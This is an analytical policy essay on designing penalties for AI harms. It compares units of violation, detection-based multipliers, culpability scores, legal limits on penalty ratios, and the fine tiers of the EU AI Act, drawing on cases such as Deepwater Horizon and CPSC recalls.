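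The two fines are similar as a share of turnover, at 0.78% and 0.65%, but very different per customer, at €78 for the large company and about 20 cents for the small one. This difference is reasonable if the aim is to deter both companies equally, since a €78 million fine would destroy the smaller one. But it means company size affects the fine much more than the number of people does.

This matters for AI because a start-up can have millions of users and hardly any revenue. The EDPB gives the example of a dating app with €500,000 in turnover that sold its customers' sensitive data. The breach is rated highly serious, so the starting amount is between €4 million and €20 million. The authority then reduces this to 0.25% of that amount, or between €10,000 and €50,000. If the app had 5 million users, the starting amount after the reduction would be at most one cent per user. Authorities don't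 have to apply the reduction, and they would have a good reason not to in a case like that.

### South Korea's ten-million threshold

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act ties the maximum fine partly to the number of people affected. The limit is normally 3% of a company's revenue. Since September 2026 it has been 10% if the company acted intentionally or with gross negligence and the breach affected at least 10 million people, about a fifth of the population. The higher limit can also apply in other cases, including repeated violations.

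For a grossly negligent company with revenue of 1 trillion won, and no other reason for the higher limit, the maximum works out like this:

| People affected | Maximum fine | Maximum per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 30 billion won | 30,000 won |
| 9,999,999 | 30 billion won | 3,000 won |
| 10,000,000 | 100 billion won | 10,000 won |
| 40,000,000 | 100 billion won | 2,500 won |

The maximum rises by 70 billion won when the number of people affected reaches ten million, and it stays the same for the next 30 million people. A company that affected 40 million people has a lower maximum per person than one that affected just under ten million.

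The actual fine doesn't have to jump when the maximum does. The regulator could fine a company 29 billion won for affecting 9.9 million people and 31 billion won for affecting 10.1 million. But a company near the threshold still has a strong reason to dispute the count. Its lawyers might argue that some people had two accounts, or that old accounts belonged to people who had died. Poor records could make these arguments easier.

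The threshold also ignores severity. A chain of clinics that recklessly leaked the psychiatric records of 3 million people couldn't reach it, while a shopping site that leaked 10 million email addresses could. A steadily rising limit would avoid the jump, though spacing the steps is a separate problem.

A breach affecting ten million people is realistic in South Korea. In 2025, under the old 3% limit, the regulator fined the mobile operator SK Telecom about 134.8 billion won for a breach that exposed the data of around 23 million subscribers. The fine came to roughly 5,800 won per subscriber.

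### When 143 products are as bad as 10 million

Under the U.S. Code's *Civil penalties* section, most violations of American product-safety law are a separate offence for every product involved, including failing to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) about a dangerous defect. If a company keeps refusing to hand over records, each day is a separate offence instead. The company must have acted knowingly, but it is treated as knowing anything a reasonable person would have found out by taking proper care.

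A 2008 amendment set the civil penalty limits at $100,000 for each violation and $15 million for a related series of violations. The CPSC's *Civil Penalties; Notice of Adjusted Maximum Amounts* (2021) raised these to $120,000 and $17.15 million for violations after 1 January 2022. The Commission adjusts the limits for inflation every five years, and its next schedule, for violations from January 2027, was due by 1 December 2026.

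At $120,000 per violation, the 143rd brings the total to $17.16 million, just over the limit for a series. A company that knowingly hides a fault in 143 toasters therefore faces the same maximum penalty as one that hides it in 10 million. For the second company, the maximum is about $1.72 per toaster, which may well be less than the cost of a repair.

Below the limit, the Commission must consider reach when it decides how much to demand. The U.S. Code requires it to consider the nature, circumstances, extent and gravity of the violation, including the nature of the defect, the severity of the injury it risked, whether anyone was injured, and how many defective products the company distributed. Unlike the EPA, the Commission therefore has to take the outcome into account. It must also consider the size of the business and try to limit the harm a penalty does to small businesses. The Code doesn't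 assign a numerical weight to any of these factors.

### Treadmills and cleaning fluid

Two penalties from 2026 came close to the limit. In August the treadmill supplier Johnson Health Tech Trading agreed to pay $16.875 million, according to the CPSC's *Johnson Health Tech Trading Agrees to Pay $16.875 Million Civil Penalty* (2026). Its Horizon T101-05 treadmills could speed up, slow down or stop without warning. Between 2018 and 2022 the company received at least 874 reports of this, at least 71 of which involved injuries. The law required the company to report the fault immediately, but it didn't. It changed its production twice in 2021, but the incidents continued.

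In January Clorox agreed to pay $14.15 million over bacteria in its Pine-Sol cleaners. CPSC staff charged that the company's own microbiologists had found contamination in early 2019, but that Clorox didn't report it until September 2022 (*Proposed Settlement Agreement, Stipulation, Order and Judgement, etc.; The Clorox Company*, 2026). The bacteria could cause serious infections in people with weakened immune systems. Clorox denied breaking the law and said it had notified the CPSC promptly after identifying the bacterial species.

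The number of treadmills comes from the CPSC's *Johnson Health Tech Trading Recalls Horizon Fitness Treadmills Due to Fall Hazard* (2022). With that figure, the two cases can be put side by side:

| | Johnson Health Tech | Clorox |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | $16.875 million | $14.15 million |
| Share of the $17.15 million limit | 98% | 83% |
| Products | About 192,000 | About 37 million |
| Injuries in the charges | At least 71 | None |
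| Penalty per product | About $88 | About 38 cents |

Clorox distributed almost 200 times as many products as Johnson Health Tech but paid a smaller penalty. Severity probably explains part of the difference, since people were hurt on the treadmills, and Johnson Health Tech's record may also explain part of it. Feldman (2026), in *Statement of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman on $16.875 Million Civil Penalty*, points out that the company had already paid two penalties for similar failures, and that repeat offenders should expect worse. At $120,000 per product, Johnson Health Tech's penalty is the maximum for only 141 treadmills, and Clorox's is the maximum for 118 bottles. Both companies had passed the point at which more products could raise the limit, which left very little room for their penalties to differ. The two figures therefore shouldn't be read as evidence of how the Commission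 weighs reach against injuries.

The 37 million figure is also questionable. It covers the bottles made between January 2021 and September 2022, a period when tests found bacteria in some of them. Clorox made about 440 million bottles of these cleaners between 2009 and 2022. If all of those count, it paid about 3 cents a bottle. As with the hospital, nobody knows how many were affected.

A penalty can exceed the limit for a single series of violations if there is more than one series. The exercise company Peloton agreed to pay $19.065 million, which is above that limit. According to the CPSC's *Peloton Agrees to Pay $19 Million Civil Penalty* (2023), the company had failed to report a hazard in its Tread+ treadmill and had distributed recalled treadmills. Lawyers can therefore dispute where one series ends and another begins, with over $17 million potentially at stake.

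### The proposal to remove the limit

Senator Peter Welch and four colleagues introduced the U.S. Senate's *Consumer Advocacy and Protection Act of 2026* (2026), which would abolish the limit for a series of violations. It would also raise the maximum for each violation from the statutory $100,000 to $250,000, a little over twice today's inflation-adjusted figure, and adjust it every year. Three more kinds of violation would be counted separately for each product. Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Mullin Introduce Legislation to Enhance Consumer Protection* (2026) announced the House version on 20 November, so the proposal is at an early stage.

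The sponsors argue mainly from the size of modern companies. Senator Peter Welch's *Consumer Advocacy and Protection (CAP) Act of 2026* (2026), a summary of the bill, cites CPSC commissioners who think the present limit is too low for companies worth billions of dollars. They seem to be right, because a penalty of $17.15 million is only 0.17% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year, and such a company could easily save more than that by delaying a recall.

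But the bill would replace a limit that is often too low with one too high to have much effect. The maximum would be $48 billion for 192,000 treadmills and $9.25 trillion for 37 million bottles. No court would impose such sums, so the penalty would depend on how the Commission applied the statutory factors, which don't indicate whether doubling the number of products should double the penalty or raise it by 10%. Feldman wants penalties to be "predictable, proportionate, and grounded in statutory penalty factors". To make them predictable without a limit for each series, the Commission would need to publish a scale for reach. A maximum tied to turnover, like the GDPR's, would also keep the figures within reason.

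### Counting barrels in the Gulf of Mexico

In one pollution case, a court did have to count a very large number of units. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil flowed from BP's well into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. The US Clean Water Act allowed a civil penalty of up to $1,100 for each barrel spilled, or up to $4,300 for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. In 2014 the judge, Carl Barbier, found that BP had been grossly negligent. The court still had to determine how many barrels had been spilled.

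Nobody had metered the flow. Both sides accepted that ships had collected 810,000 barrels before they could reach the sea, and experts estimated the rest from pressure readings and the properties of the rock. Their figures were far apart:

| | Barrels spilled into the Gulf | Maximum penalty at $4,300 each |
|---|---|---|
| BP's estimate | 2.45 million | $10.5 billion |
| Judge Barbier's finding | 3.19 million | $13.7 billion |
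| US government's estimate | 4.19 million | $18.0 billion |

The gap between the two sides' counts was worth about $7.5 billion in penalties. Even a 1% error in the judge's figure would have changed the maximum penalty by $137 million. Because each barrel added so much to the maximum, a long and expensive dispute over the count was to be expected.

BP eventually settled the civil penalty for $5.5 billion, which was 40% of the maximum and about $1,700 a barrel by the judge's count. Anadarko, which owned a quarter of the well but had not been negligent, received a penalty of $159.5 million for the same oil, or $50 a barrel. The number of barrels set the range of possible penalties, and culpability had a very large effect on where each company's penalty fell within it.

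The number of barrels is also only a rough measure of harm. The penalty was the same for a barrel that reached a marsh as for one that broke up in deep water, and the count didn't include the 11 deaths. But counting barrels made the maximum penalty rise with the size of the spill, which the CPSC's limit would not have done.

For a spill without gross negligence, the Act also let the government seek up to $37,500 a day instead of a penalty per barrel. Over 87 days, that comes to about $3.3 million, less than a thousandth of the $3.5 billion maximum at $1,100 a barrel on the judge's count.

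### Counting patients in Australia

Counting people can produce even stranger maximum penalties. In February 2022 hackers attacked Medlab, a pathology business that Australian Clinical Labs had bought two months earlier, and stole the health and financial details of about 223,000 people. Australia's privacy law then allowed a penalty of up to A$2.22 million for a serious interference with the privacy of an individual. In October 2025 the Federal Court of Australia held that the company had broken the law once for each person, which put the maximum penalty at about A$495 billion.

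*223,000 × A$2.22 million = about A$495 billion*

That is hundreds of times the company's annual revenue. The court imposed a penalty of A$5.8 million, which the company and the regulator had jointly proposed. Of this, A$4.2 million, or about A$19 a person, was for failing to protect the data. All the breaches had come from the same security failures, so it would have made little sense to punish the company as if it had made 223,000 separate decisions to neglect security.

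The rest was A$800,000 for not assessing the incident properly and A$800,000 for telling the regulator too late. These were single breaches, so the amounts didn't depend on how many people the attack affected. The court valued one late notification at as much as the exposure of about 42,000 people's data. That is reasonable, since a late warning can leave everyone unprotected. But it shows that one violation doesn't represent a fixed amount of harm, so multiplying by the number of violations is only as sensible as the amount chosen for each.

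Per-person counting still affected the penalty. If the court had found a single failure to protect the data, the maximum for it would have been A$2.22 million, a little over half of what the company paid for that failure. Counting each patient allowed the court to impose a higher penalty, though the amount it chose was still a small fraction of the new maximum.

### The unit of violation for AI

If legislators write "a fine of up to £1,000 per violation" into an AI law without defining a violation, a court will have to decide what counts as one.

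Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and it has skipped a bias test that the law requires. Fifty employers each run a copy of the software, and 400 recruiters use it. Over a year 40,000 people apply for jobs through it. Some apply to more than one employer, so the software makes 50,000 decisions. For each one it produces a score, a summary and a suggested reply, which makes 150,000 outputs. At £1,000 per violation, the fine is:

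| Unit | Number | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the model | 50 | £50,000 |
| Users (the recruiters) | 400 | £400,000 |
| People affected (the applicants) | 40,000 | £40 million |
| Decisions | 50,000 | £50 million |
| Outputs | 150,000 | £150 million |

The fine for decisions is a thousand times the fine for copies, although the company, the software and the applicants are the same. A legislator could make both fines £50 million by charging £1 million per copy, but they would differ again if the number of decisions per copy changed. If ten times as many people applied to the same 50 employers, the fine for decisions would rise to £500 million and the fine for copies would stay at £50 million.

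Copies are the worst unit for most purposes. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers may start and stop thousands of copies a day as demand changes, and each copy may serve one person or many, so the count reflects computing arrangements more than danger. If the company has published the model for anyone to download, it can't know how many copies exist. Copies make more sense for physical products, because each robot or car can be near only a limited number of people at once.

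Outputs are easy to count from a company's logs, but the company can change the number by redesigning the product. If the hiring software put its score, summary and suggested reply on one page, there might be 50,000 outputs instead of 150,000, with no benefit to the applicants. Similarly, ten short chatbot replies containing bad medical advice aren't necessarily worse than one long reply containing the same advice.

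Counting users works reasonably well when users are the people at risk, as with an app that gives them medical advice. It fails when the harm falls on people who don't use the system, such as job applicants screened by hiring software, pedestrians hit by self-driving cars, or people deceived by cloned voices.

Counting decisions works well when each one affects an identifiable person, as in hiring, lending or welfare payments. It also accounts for repetition, since an applicant whom the software ranked for five jobs was exposed to the risk five times. It is much less clear what counts as a decision for a general-purpose chatbot.

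The last option is to count everyone affected, whether or not they are users. This comes closest to what reach is meant to measure, and it is probably the best default for most AI harms. But the company may not know who these people are. An authority would then have to estimate their number, as Judge Barbier estimated the amount of oil spilled in the Deepwater Horizon case, and the company would have a strong incentive to contest the estimate.

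A limit like the CPSC's would work badly whichever unit the law used. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day and gives dangerous medical advice in one out of every 10,000. If each of those conversations is a violation, there are 1,000 a day, and the company reaches 143 violations in about three and a half hours. If the law treated them all as one series, leaving the fault in place for another year would not raise the maximum fine. A multiplier that grows more slowly than the number of people affected would be better, because each additional person would still add to the fine without taking it into the trillions.

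Simple counts don't work for misuse that could kill on a mass scale. If a chatbot helps one person make a biological weapon, there may be one user, one conversation and one harmful output, while millions of people are at risk. As in the hospital example, the authority should count the people who could have been affected as well as those who were. But it would have to weight that number by the chance that the weapon would have worked, which is much harder to estimate than how many patient files were open to the wrong staff.

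## Multipliers: why a penalty may exceed the harm

A fine equal to the harm would be enough to deter breaches if regulators caught every one. Because regulators miss some, economists multiply the harm by a number that grows as the chance of punishment falls.

### Dividing the harm by the chance of punishment

Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) assumes that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. On this assumption, offenders differ from everyone else only in their costs and benefits. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, set out the rule for fines that follows, which they trace to Jeremy Bentham in 1789.

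Suppose a breach does harm *H*, and the company has a chance *p* of having to pay a fine *F*.

1. The company's expected fine is *p × F*.
2. A company that cares only about money will go ahead if its gain is greater than *p × F*.
3. The breach does more harm than good if the gain is smaller than *H*.
4. So the company will avoid exactly the breaches that do more harm than good if *p × F = H*, which means that *F = H/p*.

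Say a health app passes its users' questions to advertisers. Each breach does £1 million of harm, and the regulator catches one in four. The fine should be £1 million divided by 0.25, or £4 million. Over four breaches, the company would pay £4 million once, which equals the total harm from all four.

The £4 million covers everything the company pays because of the breach. If the users win £1 million in compensation, the fine should be £3 million. Polinsky and Shavell would also add the state's cost of imposing the fine, since the breach causes that cost too.

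Step 3 counts the company's gain as a benefit to society, which many people would reject when the gain is illegal. If illegal gains don't count, more breaches are worth preventing, and fines should be higher.

The regulator also has to estimate *p*, and it may get it wrong. If the true chance in the health app case is 25%, this is what happens:

| Regulator's estimate of *p* | Fine | Expected fine at the true 25% |
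|---|---|---|
| 10% | £10 million | £2.5 million |
| 25% | £4 million | £1 million |
| 50% | £2 million | £500,000 |

If the estimate were 50%, the company would go ahead with a breach that earned it £600,000 and did £1 million of harm. If it were 10%, the company would spend up to £2.5 million to prevent £1 million of harm, or perhaps withdraw a useful product. Errors in the estimate also matter more when the chance is small. Mistaking 1% for 2% halves the fine, while mistaking 50% for 51% hardly changes it.

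An excessive fine does less damage when the rule is clear. Polinsky and Shavell describe a precaution that costs $700 and would prevent $1,000 of harm. At a 25% chance of punishment, any fine above $2,800 gives the company a financial reason to take the precaution. A fine of $100,000 would have the same effect, because the company can avoid it by obeying the rule. The same reasoning would apply to an AI law that required a specific test. It would apply less well to a duty to take "reasonable care", since a company that can't be sure it has done enough may spend too much on precautions.

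Court errors also weaken deterrence. Suppose a quarter of companies are taken to court whether or not they broke the law, and the court wrongly clears 10% of the guilty ones and wrongly fines 10% of the innocent. Obeying the law then lowers a company's expected fine by only 80% as much as it would if the court made no mistakes. In the health app case, the fine would have to rise from £4 million to £5 million to compensate, and some innocent companies would also pay it.

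### Can the company calculate, and can it pay?

Companies probably fit Becker's assumption better than most individuals do, because they employ people to compare costs and benefits. But the people who make the decision may not be the ones who pay. An engineer whose bonus depends on a launch date may care little about a fine imposed three years later, after she has left. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that personal criminal liability may be needed in such cases, as when employees rig bids even though their firm threatens to dismiss them.

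Even careful managers respond to what they believe is their chance of being fined, which may differ from the true chance. If they dislike risk, a smaller fine will usually deter them.

When detection is poor, a company becomes unable to pay the penalty at a lower level of harm. A company with £10 million in assets can pay the penalty for up to £10 million of harm if the regulator always catches it, but for only £2.5 million of harm if the regulator catches it a quarter of the time, because the penalty must then be four times the harm. The problem can therefore arise with harms much smaller than a catastrophe.

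### When careful companies are harder to catch

The rule also depends on *p* staying the same when a company improves its behaviour. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, illustrates this with a firm that has a 1% chance of a toxic leak that would do $6 million of damage. The firm can change its operations to reduce the damage from a leak to $5 million. That lowers the expected harm from $60,000 to $50,000, so the change is worth making if it costs less than $10,000.

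If the firm has a 25% chance of punishment either way, the change saves it only $2,500 in expected liability. Multiplying damages by 4 restores the full $10,000. But regulators may be less likely to pursue a firm that is visibly trying, and the change then brings an extra reward:

| Chance of punishment after the change | Firm's saving with no multiplier | Best multiplier, if it is the same for all firms |
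|---|---|---|
| 25%, as before | $2,500 | 4 |
| 20% | $5,000 | 2 |
| 10% | $10,000 | 1 |
| 5% | $12,500 | 0.8 |

In the 10% case, the firm already has the right incentive without a multiplier. If the law still multiplied damages by 4, the firm would save $40,000 by making the change, so it would be willing to spend almost that much to prevent $10,000 of harm.

A court could avoid this by setting a separate multiplier for each firm. The careless firm would pay four times $6 million, or $24 million, and the careful firm ten times $5 million, or $50 million. This gives the right incentives, but a judge would probably struggle to justify charging the careful firm more than twice as much. Craswell finds that few legal systems, if any, calculate multipliers this way. American competition law, for instance, triples the damages for everyone.

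With AI, taking more care may instead raise the chance of punishment. A company that audits its hiring software and keeps full logs creates the evidence a regulator needs to prove a breach. Suppose that in Craswell's example the careless firm had a 10% chance of punishment and the careful firm had a 25% chance. The careless firm's expected liability would be $6,000 and the careful firm's would be $12,500. Applying a multiplier to both would widen the gap.

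A lower fine for companies that report their own breaches would help. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a $1,000 fine with a 10% chance of detection, which makes the expected fine $100. If the state charges $95 to anyone who confesses, people will confess, deterrence will barely fall, and the state will save the cost of investigating. When the full fine is *H/p*, the fine for confessing is slightly less than *H*, so a company that reports itself should pay roughly the amount of the harm, with no multiplier for detection. However, a company that never looks for bias has nothing to confess, so the law would also have to require audits.

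### Multipliers for severity and for blame

Dividing by *p* makes up for the breaches that the regulator misses. The severity and culpability multipliers described earlier have other purposes and do not depend on the chance of punishment.

Arguments about punitive damages often mix up these reasons. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award such damages only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Calandrillo (2012) would award them even against a company that did nothing outrageous, if it had escaped liability before, whether by design or by luck. He also objects to enormous awards based only on morally offensive conduct. American tort law, by contrast, generally requires reprehensible or intentional conduct for punitive damages.

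In the Tesla verdict, the total award, including $200 million in punitive damages, was about 5.7 times the compensation. If the purpose was to make up for escaped liability, that multiplier would be right if Tesla could expect to pay for about 18% of the harm it caused in this way. The true share could be much higher because a fatal crash is hard to miss, although courts may not trace every such crash to the software. If the jurors were punishing Tesla for its conduct, the 18% is irrelevant, and the question is whether the conduct was bad enough to justify $200 million.

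Blame and detection overlap when a company hides what it did. Deleting logs, for example, makes the company more blameworthy and lowers *p*, the probability of detection. A regulator that raises both multipliers because of the deleted logs should be able to explain why raising one wasn't enough.

### How American courts multiply for culpability

American federal courts use a culpability multiplier when they sentence companies and other organizations for crimes such as fraud. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025) begins with a "base fine", which is the greatest of three amounts:

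- a figure from a table, based on the seriousness of the offence
- the organization's financial gain
- the financial loss it caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly

Amendments from the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2026) set the table's range at $10,000 to $200 million for offences from 1 November 2026. The maximum was previously $150 million.

The court then works out a culpability score. Every organization starts with 5 points. It can gain up to 5 more if senior people took part in the offence or ignored it, depending on how many employees it has. Previous offences and obstructing the investigation also add points. An effective compliance programme takes off 3, and reporting the offence, cooperating and accepting responsibility can take off 5. The score determines the lowest and highest multipliers:

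| Culpability score | Minimum multiplier | Maximum multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 10 or more | 2 | 4 |

For example, a company with 6,000 employees might lie to banks about how well its AI tool detects fraud. The banks lose $20 million, the company gains $8 million, and the table amount is $10 million. The base fine is the largest of these, $20 million. If a senior executive took part, the score is 10 and the fine range is $40 million to $80 million. The score falls below zero, and the range to $1 million to $4 million, if a junior salesman lied without any senior involvement and the company had an effective compliance programme and promptly reported him. The highest possible fine is therefore 80 times the lowest for the same loss.

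The Commission intends this spread to encourage companies to prevent, detect and report crimes themselves. It doesn't use a separate multiplier for the chance of detection, although some of its reasoning is similar. According to the commentary in Justia's *Determining the Fine*, larger organizations get more points partly because they are more likely to have committed other crimes where managers widely tolerate an offence.

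The Commission excludes some offences, such as environmental crimes, from the culpability multipliers, so the method isn't a ready-made model for harms that are hard to express as a financial gain or loss.

### Counting severity twice

The Commission takes the greatest of the three amounts instead of adding them up. The table figure for a fraud already depends partly on the loss, so adding the loss to it would charge the company twice for the same harm.

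A severity multiplier can count the severity of a harm twice. Suppose biased hiring software turns away 2,000 qualified applicants, who lose £1,000 each on average, so the measured harm is £2 million. If the chance of punishment is 50%, the fine should be £4 million. A regulator that then tripled the fine because the harm was serious would charge £12 million, even though the £1,000 figure already reflected how serious the harm was.

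The mistake also distorts comparisons between cases. If another company's software cost 2,000 applicants £100 each, the measured harm would be a tenth as large. With a severity multiplier of 3 for the first company and 1 for the second, the first would pay 30 times as much for 10 times the harm. A multiplier for reach would cause the same distortion, since measured harm already doubles when the number of applicants doubles.

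So severity and reach multipliers should be applied to a standard starting amount, such as the £100,000 for the insulin tool. The result is a rough substitute for measuring the harm. If a regulator has measured the harm but left something out, such as the humiliation of being rejected unfairly, it should add an estimate for that, even if it is hard to value, instead of multiplying the whole sum.

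### Why worse conduct should always cost more

A company that has decided to break the law can still choose a less harmful violation. Penalties that rise with the harm give it a reason to do so, an effect economists call "marginal deterrence." In Polinsky and Shavell's example, each gallon of waste a polluter dumps in a lake does $100 of harm. If the expected fine rises from $100 for one gallon to $500 for five, the polluter has a reason to stop at one.

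A fine of *H/p* has this effect automatically, until it reaches the statutory maximum. Suppose the maximum is £20 million and the chance of punishment is 25%:

| Harm | *H/p* | Actual fine | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 million | £4 million | £4 million | £1 million |
| £5 million | £20 million | £20 million | £5 million |
| £10 million | £40 million | £20 million | £5 million |
| £100 million | £400 million | £20 million | £5 million |

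The company stops paying for additional harm once the harm reaches £5 million, even though the maximum fine is £20 million. If the chance of punishment were 10%, it would stop at £2 million. A flat maximum therefore weakens deterrence most where harm is least likely to be detected. If a company discovers that it has already done £5 million of harm, the fine gives it no financial reason to fix the fault before the harm reaches £100 million.

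Marginal deterrence is also an argument against very high fines for minor breaches, because a company that already faces the maximum fine for a small breach faces no larger fine for a serious one. Becker's approach, by contrast, suggests that the state could save money by raising fines and employing fewer inspectors. A $10,000 fine with a 10% chance of detection has the same expected cost as a $4,000 fine with a 25% chance. In the simplest model, the cheapest policy is therefore to impose the maximum fine for every breach and inspect rarely.

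Polinsky and Shavell add that the same inspectors often find both minor and serious breaches. Because there must be enough inspectors to deter serious breaches, minor ones don't need the maximum fine. Still, if legislators can't raise the maximum, they may have to set fines for minor breaches so low that some companies ignore them. The state could also put more effort into detecting the worst breaches, provided it can look for them separately.

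### Legal limits on ratios

American courts limit how far punitive damages can exceed compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a $145 million punitive award against an insurer where compensation was $1 million. It said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy constitutional due process, and that a ratio of 1 to 1 might be the limit when compensation is substantial.

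Utah's highest court had defended the award partly on the ground that State Farm would face punishment in only one of every 50,000 cases. Under the *H/p* rule, that would justify a multiplier of 50,000. The Supreme Court answered that the figure had no bearing on whether the award was proportionate to the harm. But it didn't reject the economic argument completely, because it accepted that a higher ratio may be justified where an injury is hard to detect.

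*Exxon Shipping v. Baker* (2008) arose from the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska. The Supreme Court cut punitive damages from $2.5 billion to $507.5 million, the same amount as the compensation. It based this limit on maritime law, not the Constitution. The Court again mentioned low odds of detection as a possible reason for a higher award, but that reason fit this case poorly because a supertanker spill is hard to hide.

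These ratios can be turned into chances of punishment. The total that a company pays is the compensation plus the punitive damages, so a ratio of 1 to 1 makes it pay twice the harm:

| Highest ratio of punitive damages to compensation | Total payment | Lowest chance of punishment it makes up for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 2 × harm | 50% |
| 3 to 1, as three attorneys general want for Tesla | 4 × harm | 25% |
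| 9 to 1 | 10 × harm | 10% |

If victims win lawsuits over fewer than one in ten such injuries, the company pays less than the harm it causes, even under the highest of these limits.

Courts apply a looser test to fines paid to the state. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court held that taking all of the $357,144 a traveller had failed to declare on leaving the country would be grossly disproportional to the offence. The EU's principle of proportionality similarly requires a penalty to fit the gravity of the breach and to be no harsher than its purpose demands. In *Chmielewski* (2015), the Court of Justice rejected a Hungarian fine of 60% of the cash a traveller had failed to declare.

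An economist might have defended both penalties because hidden cash is hard to find. The two courts instead compared the penalties with the seriousness of not filling in a form, and neither set a ratio. The EDPB still allows a European data-protection authority to add a multiplier for deterrence, but the authority would have to show that the final amount is proportionate to the breach itself.

### Which AI harms come to light

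A self-driving car crash is almost impossible to hide, but when hiring software ranks applicants unfairly, even the employer may not know. Suppose regulators catch 90% of the breaches that cause crashes and 2% of those that cause biased rankings, and that each breach does £1 million of harm in total. Dividing the harm by the chance of detection gives a fine of about £1.1 million for the crash and £50 million for the biased ranking.

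An injury harms a person more than a rejection does, but *H* already includes that difference. The multiplier depends only on the chance of punishment. Severe harm tends to attract investigators, which raises that chance, so the worst harms will often need the smallest multipliers.

There are exceptions, because noticing a harm is only part of catching the company responsible. When a criminal uses a cloned voice to steal someone's savings, the victim will probably notice the theft but may never learn which company's software produced the voice. If victims notice 90% of such frauds, investigators trace 20% of those to a particular tool, and regulators can prove a breach in half of the traced cases, the chance of punishment is 9% and the multiplier would be about 11.

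A multiplier of 50 for biased rankings would be hard to use. It rests on a guess about undetected breaches, many companies couldn't pay the fine, and a court might well find it disproportionate. If compulsory bias audits raised the chance of punishment from 2% to 20%, the fine could fall from £50 million to £5 million with the same expected cost to the company. The audits would also reveal bias early enough to correct it. Although they would cost money, these benefits are a strong reason to improve detection before raising maximum fines.

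### Do larger fines change what companies do?

Curl and Rozenshtein also draw on research on deterrence to argue that the certainty of punishment matters far more than its severity, so monitoring AI companies may be more valuable than increasing statutory penalties. They don't offer data on AI companies. In the simple formula, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling the fine, so their claim must rest on evidence about how people behave. Becker reported that people with judicial experience also believed certainty matters more than severity, and added that none of the prominent theories of crime explained it.

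Some evidence on how companies respond to fines comes from pollution control. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) studied American pulp and paper mills and found that one additional fine reduced violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year, mostly because other mills took notice. Warnings and other measures without a fine had no detectable effect. This is good evidence that fines can work, but it concerns whether a regulator imposes a fine more than how large the fine is.

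Stafford (2002), in *The Effect of Punishment on Firm Compliance with Hazardous Waste Regulations*, addresses penalty size more directly. She found that violations fell only modestly after the EPA sharply increased its hazardous-waste penalties in 1991. Factories are easier to inspect than software, and the mills could see their neighbours being fined. An AI company that expects nobody to notice a biased ranking may respond even less to a larger fine.

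## Impact tiers: what AI laws sort breaches by

An impact tier is a band of harm with its own range of penalties, such as the four harm categories used to penalize unsafe workplaces in England. The main AI laws don't use impact tiers. The European Union sets its maximum fines mostly by which rule a company broke, New York sets them by whether the company has broken the law before, and California has one maximum for all breaches. The severity of a breach can affect the fine within those maximums, but the laws don't specify by how much.

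### Three maximums in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and is taking effect in stages. National authorities enforce much of it, and *Article 99* of the Act limits the fines they can impose:

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Using or selling AI for a prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| Breaking most other duties of companies that make, sell or use AI systems | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
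| Giving an authority false, incomplete or misleading information when it asks for some | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover |

For a large company, the higher of the two figures applies.

These tiers reflect a judgement legislators made in advance about how harmful different kinds of conduct are. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) describes the prohibited practices as "particularly harmful and abusive". This law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and, among other changes, banned AI systems designed to generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people who haven't consented. Since 2 December 2026, a large company that puts such a system on the market has faced the 7% maximum, regardless of how many images, if any, the system has produced.

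The authority considers severity and reach when it sets a fine below the maximum. Article 99(7) lists ten factors. The first covers the gravity and duration of the breach, its consequences, the purpose of the AI system and, where appropriate, the number of people affected and the damage they suffered. Others include the company's size, its profit from the breach, whether it acted intentionally, and whether it reported itself. The list covers most of what is needed to calculate a fine, but it doesn't assign a number to any factor.

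The article refers to damage that people "suffered", which suggests actual harm. It doesn't mention people who could have been hurt but weren't, whereas the EDPB's method for data-protection fines counts them. An authority could still treat potential harm as part of the breach's gravity. It could also consider the system's purpose, since a fault in software that decides which hospital patients to treat first is more dangerous than one in software that recommends films. But a company whose faulty system happened to hurt nobody could argue for a lower fine.

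Much of the middle tier has no practical effect yet. The Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in certain regulated products to 2 August 2028. The duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot has applied since August 2026.

### One maximum for general-purpose models

The European Commission itself fines the makers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and underlie products such as ChatGPT. The European Commission's *Article 101* gives the current text, which has a single maximum of €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. That maximum applies if the company:

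- breaks the Act's rules on these models
- refuses a request for information, or gives a false or incomplete answer
- refuses to let the Commission evaluate the model
- ignores a measure that the Commission has requested, such as withdrawing the model.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum for refusing information or access, at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. Article 101 contains no such tier. The 1% figure comes from Article 99, where it covers false information about AI systems. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the two maximums differ by €400 million.

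Article 101 lists fewer factors than Article 99. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, whether the fine is proportionate and appropriate, and any commitments the company has made. The list doesn't include the number of people affected or the damage they suffered, although both could count towards gravity. The Commission can impose a fine only if it finds that the company acted intentionally or negligently, whereas Article 99 treats intent or negligence as one of ten factors.

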